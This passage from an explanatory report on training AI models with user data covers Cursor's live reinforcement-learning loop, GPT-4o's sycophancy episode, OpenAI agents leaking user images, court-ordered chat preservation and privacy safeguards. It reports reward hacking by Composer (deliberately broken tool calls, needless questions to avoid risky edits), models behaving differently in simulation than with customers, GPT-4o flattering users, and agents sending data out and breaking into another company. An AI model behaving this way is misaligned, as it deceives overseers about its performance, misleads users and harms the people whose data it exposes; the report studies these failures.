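4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

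One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer a day.

Coding models usually train in simulated environments. Developers can reproduce a computer, its files and its commands fairly accurately, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Live use avoids this problem because the users are real, and it gives the model no simulation to exploit. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and will try tricks in the simulation that it does not use with customers.

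In live training, the model gets only one attempt at each task, which makes failures hard to interpret. In a simulation, it can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and if 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the other four probably failed because of something the model did. When a user is unhappy with a single live attempt, the developer can't easily tell whether the model worked badly or the task was impossible. Cursor needs very large batches of interactions to average out differences between tasks. Keeping the data on-policy, so that it comes from the model being trained, avoids a further source of error. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it stops helping.

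Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. It ran the test in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the post gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 10% of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied reply, about 9.7% would now. That gain is small for one user but may be worthwhile across millions of requests, especially if Cursor can repeat it. The drop in latency is the largest change and the hardest to attribute, because the post gives no reason for it.

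### Broken commands and needless questions

Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved tool calls, which are structured requests Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward.

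Composer can learn this behavior without intending to cheat. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt brings an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call brings no reward or penalty. Training keeps making honest attempts at such tasks less likely, which makes broken calls more likely because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

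The other case was harder to recognize as a fault. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilized.

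Tab's reward has the same structure, since it is zero when Tab shows no suggestion. This works as intended for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But if a programmer asks Composer to fix a function and it responds with a question, the function still needs fixing.

The questions could also have made Composer look better in an A/B test. Suppose it makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it asks questions instead of making the 10 riskiest edits, five of which would have been kept, users keep 75 of 90. The share kept rises from 80% to 83.3%, a relative increase of about 4%. That is more than the gain Cursor reported, although users have five fewer useful edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but the reported gain is hard to interpret without the number of edits.

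### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object to the cheating. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

The argument depends mostly on that "if." In both of Cursor's cases, the reward failed to capture what users wanted, and their dissatisfaction did not correct it. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance never affected training. Engineers found the needless questions by watching the editing rate. The post doesn't mention how they found the broken calls.

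The claim is still partly right, because live use gives a developer many measurements besides the reward, and a model that improves on one by cheating will often do worse on another. But somebody has to choose and check those measurements, and users can't object to a fault they haven't noticed. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is enough time to see that a program crashes but often not enough to discover a security hole. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because users will judge finished work.

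### Whose code the loop can use, and how much it adds

The post on Composer doesn't specify which customers supply the data. Under its terms, Cursor doesn't train on code from anyone who has Privacy Mode on, and teams have it on by default, so the data presumably comes mostly from individuals who have left it off. Jackson and colleagues hope to adapt Composer to particular organizations whose code differs from the usual, but most organizations would first have to turn Privacy Mode off.

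User reactions also account for only part of what Composer can do. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated environments. It started training on live users' reactions only after that. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for the training, called this live stage the "cherry on top". Cassano pointed out that a bad model can't learn from live use, because people would stop using it and give no feedback.

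Cursor trained the next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Cursor also added written hints to the training, such as a list of better commands after a wrong one. Cursor has now replaced Composer 1.5 twice, and the A/B figures for that model don't show how much live feedback contributes to its successors. By November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok in its menu of models.

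### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

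OpenAI explained the episode twice within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated May 2, 2025, it gave more detail and was less certain about the cause.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

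OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how such changes can favor flattery when combined. Suppose a candid answer normally scores 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18, so a team testing the changes separately would see a smaller lead but no reversal. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and reinforcement learning starts to favor it.

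The two accounts also leave some doubt about what was new. According to the first, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to select good answers for a model to imitate.

### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) generally looked good before the release. None of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Their *New York Times* investigation draws on interviews with more than 40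 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who liked the new version. The tests measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. They confirmed that the training had produced a model people approved of. But they were a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-ups, because a model that wins approval by flattery will do well in both training and testing.

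The expert testers, who chat with each candidate model and judge its behavior, came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI says some of them felt the model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees recalled that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. In either case, OpenAI relied on favorable metrics and released the model despite a human judgment against it.

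The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the model's flattery obvious. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

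Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

### Preferences, return visits and growth

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article that the blogger ziyunli quotes at length. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to their question and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained the model on these choices and called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Users liked the approach, so engineers kept relying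 on it in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

This would help explain why removing one update did not remove the sycophancy. The signals may also do little to make a model more capable or helpful. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on them improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Meta's experiment with hearts similarly made the model more cheerful and better liked but no more helpful.

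Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that HH won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and his team. The reporters' article supports the claim that return visits helped OpenAI choose between finished versions, but it doesn't show that the company used them as a reward in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* makes a stronger claim, treating the choice of HH as a sign that OpenAI systematically optimized ChatGPT for retention. The two claims differ less than they seem to, because a company that trains several versions and releases the one that brings people back most often is also selecting for whatever brings them back.

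OpenAI disputes that it tries to hold people's attention. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is often a fair inference, since a person who gets good help with her taxes may well come back with a question about her lease. But the inference can fail. Users also returned more often to HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

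Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman asked staff in December to make "better use of user signals". Tangermann interprets this as a decision to increase engagement even if it made the model more sycophantic, but the quoted phrase doesn't establish that, because OpenAI could also use the signals better by giving them less weight or checking them against other evidence.

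### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave expert testers' judgments more weight and planned trial releases for volunteers. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but did not explain how it would measure it.

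OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was released in August 2025. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more often. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the improvement came from changing the weight given to user feedback, so GPT-5's results don't show how well that change works by itself.

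Some users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and let people choose between several personalities. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models* acknowledged that some of these users would find the loss frustrating. According to The Decoder, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm.

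OpenAI still trains on ChatGPT conversations, as its European summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms, but it has not published how much weight user ratings carry in its current models. Outsiders now have a larger part in checking those models than they did in April 2025, when the people who doubted HH worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

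### A fast loop and a slow one

| | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User signal | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies and other reactions | Thumbs up and thumbs down, among other rewards |
| Time between versions | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | Usually months |
| Fault disclosed | None | Broken tool calls; needless questions | Sycophancy |
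| What revealed it | – | Monitoring, for the questions | Expert testers before release; complaints and monitoring after it |
| Published measurement of the effect | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits kept +2.28%, dissatisfied replies −3.13%, latency −10.3% | None |

The table doesn't list Composer's exact reward, which Cursor keeps secret. The reactions in its column are those that Cursor has mentioned publicly.

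Frequent updates let a company correct a mistake the same day, but they can also hide one. Users noticed immediately when a single update changed GPT-4o a lot, whereas Composer changes a little at a time. If each new version made 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, a routine test would probably miss the drop. After 120 versions, or a month at four a day, the editing rate would have fallen by 45%. A company that updates this often has to compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

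The signals also differ in how closely they track the user's real interest. A programmer who keeps an edit usually has some evidence that it works, because she can run the program, while someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about leaving a job has only the advice to judge by. This makes Cursor's signals easier to trust. Its two reward hacks came from the rules for converting reactions into rewards, whereas OpenAI's problem came partly from the reactions themselves, since people did like the answers.

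Of the three, Tab is the strongest evidence that user data changes a model's behavior. Its reward leads directly to the change Cursor measured, and it is hard to see where else the company could have found 400 million chances a day to observe what programmers want. Composer's gains are small, and they came on top of abilities the model had learned elsewhere. The GPT-4o update had by far the most visible effect, but OpenAI changed several things at once and never published a comparison without the thumbs ratings. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had reviewed the update and traced the effect to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first public account, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but in its second, more detailed one, it called user feedback only a likely contributor.

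ChatGPT users who had opted out of training by April 2025 still received the flattering model, as everyone else did.

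## Stored conversations that leaked or had to be kept, and the safeguards

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 cases in which its AI agents leaked images that people had put into ChatGPT. The agents sent the images from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to image-hosting sites. Opting out of training kept people's images out of the leak. Mills calls the leak the first publicly known example of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

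### Why the images were there

The images came from accounts that had training switched on. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says the account holders had "agreed" to training, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is more accurate because training is on by default.

OpenAI had processed the images before its agents could reach them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company first removed the account details, then used a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. That list does not include faces. A face or front door can identify someone even in a photograph with no text, so this process may protect images less well than text.

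OpenAI says it cannot link the images back to user accounts. That protects users from anyone who finds a picture, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from warning someone that their photo of a rash or a passport was posted, or from confirming it if they ask.

OpenAI excludes business tiers and the API from training by default, so those customers' images should not have been in the systems that leaked. The exclusion protects them only from leaks of training data. Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told Mills that an agent working for a company could still reveal sensitive information it was given for a task.

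According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, OpenAI declined to say when its agents had posted the images, or whether they showed real people or were AI-generated. The number of images is also slightly unclear, because Constantin writes of 53 images, but The Brussels Times points out that 53 cases could mean 53 users with several images each.

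The known harm is limited. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address, and the hosting sites have removed most of the images. The leaks also happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to a more serious incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. However, the 53 cases are only those OpenAI had found by late September, and it expected the review to take months.

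### An order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. The newspaper also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles, and the evidence is in users' conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

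Under the order, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats from the covered accounts beyond its usual 30-day limit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the tiers affected. The table compares them with the tiers in a later sample of 20 million conversations.

| OpenAI tier | Training by default | Preservation order, 2025 | Sample of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
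| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Covered | Included |
| ChatGPT Team, now called Business | No | Covered | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Exempt | Excluded |
| Ordinary API | No | Covered | Excluded |
| API with Zero Data Retention | No | Exempt | Excluded |

The customer's tier therefore affected both what OpenAI could train on and what a court could reach, but chats excluded from training were not always out of a court's reach. A small company on the Team plan had the usual business exclusion from training, yet OpenAI had to keep chats that the company's employees deleted. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with Zero Data Retention because it never stores their prompts and outputs.

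The order didn't make any of this data eligible for training. OpenAI kept it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve conversations as of September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on October 9 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep what it had already preserved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news organizations named, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users are. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that someone deleted in July 2025, depending on where that person lived.

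### Twenty million conversations

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs. The news organizations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the 20 million were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) adds that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. Neither source lists an exception for people who had opted out of training, so the sample probably included their conversations.

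OpenAI agreed to create the sample of 20 million conversations but not to hand over all of it. It wanted to search the sample for passages from the plaintiffs' works and produce only the matching chats. The news organizations had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered statistics from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by subject or purpose.

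Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the news were relevant, because OpenAI's defense relied partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things. She also found the privacy burden small, since OpenAI would de-identify the conversations and a protective order would limit who could see them. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

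OpenAI's strongest objection was that the court was being inconsistent. It had allowed the *Times* to withhold its own staff's chat logs, which contained the same kind of private material, even though the newspaper is a party to the case and ChatGPT's users are not. The judge's answer is also reasonable, because a company that defends itself by describing how customers use its product should not be the only side to see the evidence. In a separate copyright case, Anthropic had itself offered a sample of 5 million records.

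On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They date from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered" and reports that the parties still had to discuss privacy protections.

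In July, the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider in a lawsuit can therefore face complaints from users for keeping conversations and from its opponents for deleting them.

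In a brief filed on October 23, 2026, OpenAI argued that its expert had found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one for every 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the figure is right, the plaintiffs' lawyers received a vast number of private conversations that contained very few direct copies, though they were looking for more than copying. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides' requests for a decision without a trial were still before Judge Stein in November.

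### What each safeguard protects

A provider can expose a conversation by losing control of the stored copy, as OpenAI did with the images, or by having to surrender it. A model trained on the conversation can also repeat part of it to somebody else. Christakis cites a study from Stanford and Yale in which researchers prompted leading closed models into reproducing thousands of words of their training data. Some safeguards address only one of these risks, and most reduce what a model can learn. The table's entries are mainly inferences from how each safeguard works.

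| Safeguard | Exposure of the stored copy | Repetition by a model | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Usually less harmful | Less likely for the details removed | Slightly less |
| Short retention | Less likely | Unchanged for models already trained | Less, if chats expire before use |
| Differential privacy in training | Unchanged | Strictly limited | Less, especially about rare subjects |
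| Aggregates or synthetic data | Less likely, if the originals stay out of training systems | Less likely | Less detail |
| Sealed processing | Much less likely | Ruled out, if nothing leaves the sealed system | Nothing from those chats |

### De-identification

Removing names and account numbers has little effect on the model's performance and makes most leaks less harmful. But even an accurate filter can miss details in long texts. Privacy Filter missed 2% of personal details on its benchmark. At that rate, if misses are independent, it would miss at least one detail in about 18% of letters that contain ten. Real conversations may be harder to filter than the benchmark.

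Even a de-identification filter that worked perfectly would leave private information behind. In its objection to Judge Wang's orders, OpenAI (2025) said its process for the court sample was not designed to remove details that are private but don't directly identify anyone, such as medical facts, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code. A month earlier, it had reassured users by describing how it was scrubbing the same conversations. The limits of de-identification are real, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in stressing them to a judge, and they apply equally to conversations it uses for training.

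Such details can also identify a person when combined. OpenAI told the court that in 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters worked out who one of them was. Chats usually contain much more context than searches. National Law Review warns that context can still identify a person after Privacy Filter has masked the direct identifiers.

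Whoever holds the data can reduce this risk by removing context too, but that makes the text less useful for training.

### Keeping conversations for less time

Deletion is the simplest protection against a leak or a court order, because nobody can post or demand a conversation that no longer exists. In the New York case, the sample of 20 million chats did not include those that users had deleted before the preservation order. A promise to delete later is weaker, because a court can suspend it, as the judge did with the 30-day limit. The order did not affect Zero Data Retention, which leaves nothing to delete.

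A short retention period does not remove copies that a provider has already put into a training set. It also prevents the provider from reusing old chats for later models or learning from delayed outcomes. If users can shorten storage only by deleting a conversation, they may lose one they wanted to continue.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. Applied to training, it compares two runs, one with a particular conversation in the dataset and one without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. For every possible set of resulting models, the method must guarantee:

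> P(a model in the set, with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(a model in the set, without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If both were 0, the conversation could have no effect, and a model with that guarantee for every conversation would learn nothing from any of them.

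Epsilon is easier to understand as a limit on what a snoop can find out. Suppose someone studies the finished model to learn whether Dana's chat was in the training set, and starts out thinking the chance is 50%. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits how sure he can become:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty the snoop can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
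| 8 | About 3,000 times | 99.97% |

These figures are worst cases. With an ε of 8, the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out someone becoming 99.97% certain, but this doesn't mean that anyone actually could.

To get such a guarantee, developers usually calculate how each example would shift the model's weights at each training step, cap the size of that shift and add random noise to the total. The cap limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what is left of it. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in a million chats, because the noise is small compared with a million shifts in the same direction, but not a bank account number that appears in only one chat.

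A privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as one example as on ε. *Flipping the Dialogue* got about three training examples from each conversation. If the guarantee covers single examples with an ε of 1, a conversation split into three is protected with an ε of 3, so including it in training could change the odds of a given result by a factor of up to about 20, instead of 2.7. Protecting a person requires treating all their conversations as a single unit, which takes more noise.

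Differential privacy can make a model much less capable. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google judged that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model on chats with differential privacy may well reduce quality less, since the model already has most of its abilities. The model also loses more on rare subjects, because the noise hides a rare disease as effectively as a bank account number. Christakis notes that experts advising the European Data Protection Board recommend the method only in "appropriate scenarios".

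Differential privacy would not have prevented the image leak. It limits what a trained model reveals, while OpenAI's agents had access to the images themselves. Differential privacy also doesn't remove common patterns, so a model could still learn from millions of ratings that people like flattery.

### Learning from totals or invented examples

A provider can also learn from conversations without training on their text. Classifiers can count how many chats concern tenancy disputes, medical questions or broken code, and developers can then write or generate new examples in those proportions. In the New York case, the court told the parties in May 2025 to investigate API logs through classifiers and other information that excludes their content, but it later ordered OpenAI to hand over the full text of consumer chats.

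Totals protect people well if the groups are large, but a count of one in a small village can still identify a person. Totals also omit most of what makes a conversation useful for training. A developer can learn from a statistic that 2% of users ask for letters to landlords, but not that the model keeps getting the dates wrong.

Synthetic conversations can restore some of this detail. A developer can train one model on real chats, have it write invented ones, and train the chatbot only on those. If the original images or chats stay in a locked system, agents in the training system can leak only the invented material. However, the first model can copy passages from the real chats into the invented ones. Training the first model with differential privacy limits that risk, and the guarantee covers everything made from its output, however often developers reuse it. The invented chats will still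 lack the unusual cases hidden by the noise that differential privacy adds, and they won't contain real users' reactions to the answers.

### Encrypted and sealed processing

In end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company that carries it cannot read it. This works for messages between two people, but in a chatbot conversation the recipient is the provider's model, which needs the readable text. The model can run on the user's device instead, but a phone can't hold the largest models.

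Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp handle requests on servers designed to keep the text from the company that runs them. Meta's system uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The user's device checks what software the server is running before sending it encrypted data. Christakis reports that both systems are designed to keep no user data after answering a request. Users still have to trust the hardware and the software design, but they no longer rely only on a privacy policy.

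End-to-end encryption largely rules out training on conversations. Knodel and colleagues conclude that using end-to-end encrypted content to train shared models is incompatible with the encryption. Under the guarantee they describe, nobody but the sender and recipient may learn anything about a message, even its first letter. A shared model trained on messages gives other users something derived from them. They therefore require that a person's encrypted content, when processed outside the user's device, be used only to fulfill that person's requests.

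OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was developing client-side encryption for ChatGPT, which would help stop anyone except the user, even OpenAI, from reading messages. It gave no release date. Automated systems would check for safety problems, and only serious cases could reach a small team of human reviewers. If OpenAI could not read a stored conversation, it would have no readable log to train on, leak or hand to a court, but it would also lose most of its ability to find out why an answer had gone wrong.

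### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a compromise that would seal only the most sensitive conversations. Under his "Sealed Mode", providers would offer a clearly labeled place for subjects such as health and mental health, with six protections on by default:

- no training, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance;
- personalization that stays inside the sealed area and that the user can view and delete;
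- no ads, and no use of the conversations to choose ads elsewhere;
- short retention;
- human access only in exceptional, recorded cases;
- strict controls on staff access, with periodic independent review.

A temporary chat disappears from the user's history, which is inconvenient for someone managing a long illness. Sealed Mode would let that person continue the same conversation for months while restricting what the provider's staff and systems could do with it. Christakis wants some form of independent verification, because without it the name could be little more than a marketing label.

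Sealed Mode is still a proposal, so no one yet knows how many people would use it or how it would affect a model. It would probably remove many health conversations from training, and health was the most common topic in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. The provider would have to find other medical examples or accept a model with less training on health questions. Conversations on other subjects can also be sensitive. Dana's letter contains a bank account number and her landlord's address, but she would have no reason to open a health area to write it.

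The six default protections would not necessarily stop a court either. A judge can suspend short retention, as Wang did, and can order a company to produce anything it can read. Christakis leaves encryption out of the six defaults but includes "cryptographic hardening" when he repeats the proposal in his recommendations. That addition could matter more than the six defaults to someone worried about a lawsuit.

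## What regulators, courts and legislators have done

Unless a law requires a safeguard, a provider can drop it by changing its terms. Regulators and legislators have tried four ways of controlling what companies train on: requiring them to tell people about the training, requiring them to let people refuse, requiring them to ask for separate consent, and ordering them to delete models they trained unlawfully. Few of the resulting cases were about chatbot conversations, so much of the evidence comes from cases about social media posts, photos and voice recordings.

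### Europe's three-step test

OpenAI, Google and JetBrains all rely on legitimate interests, one of the legal bases in the GDPR, to train on user data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how to check such a claim in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must show three things:

1. It has an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
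2. It needs the personal data for that purpose. The claim fails if a less intrusive method would work just as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

If Dana lived in the EU, OpenAI would pass the first step easily. At the second step, it could argue that a model learns things from real requests that it doesn't learn from invented ones. It would have more trouble justifying its use of the bank account number in her letter, because a placeholder would work just as well.

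The third step depends heavily on what Dana could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that a passage in a privacy policy does not create that expectation by itself, and that regulators should also consider her relationship with the company, the nature of the service and its privacy settings. Most regular chatbot users in the British survey did not know that companies could use their data this way, which weakens a provider's argument on this point. The argument is weaker still for Dana's landlord, who has no relationship with OpenAI and may not know that anyone pasted his letter into a chatbot.

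If the balance tips against the company, it can add safeguards, such as replacing real names with invented ones, waiting a while between collecting the data and training on it, or letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts.

An unconditional opt-out goes further than the GDPR's right to object. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, but only for reasons connected with their particular situation, and the company can still continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests. ChatGPT account holders can opt out with a switch, without giving a reason. The switch is available only to them, so the landlord would have to object under Article 21.

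Under the opinion, regulators can also respond to unlawful training by fining the company, limiting its use of the data for a time, or ordering it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing a part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. However, the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data, even if the company trained the model unlawfully. A provider therefore has good reason to argue that its finished model is anonymous. The EDPB requires evidence for this claim. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

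The EDPB leaves the weighing in each company's case to individual regulators, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

### Meta's training on European users' data

The EDPB wrote its opinion because of a dispute over Meta's plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, persuaded the company to pause the plan and then asked the EDPB for guidance. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that during the pause, which lasted almost a year, Meta gave clearer notices, made objecting easier, de-identified the data and filtered the models' outputs.

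In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead with its plan to use public posts and comments, as well as the questions people asked Meta AI. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, Meta would start on May 27 and reserved the right to use past and future data from all adult users. Anyone who didn't want this had to object.

On May 12, a consumer group in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. It argued that a general reference to legitimate interests was not enough, and that the matter was urgent because data is hard to retrieve once a model has been trained on it.

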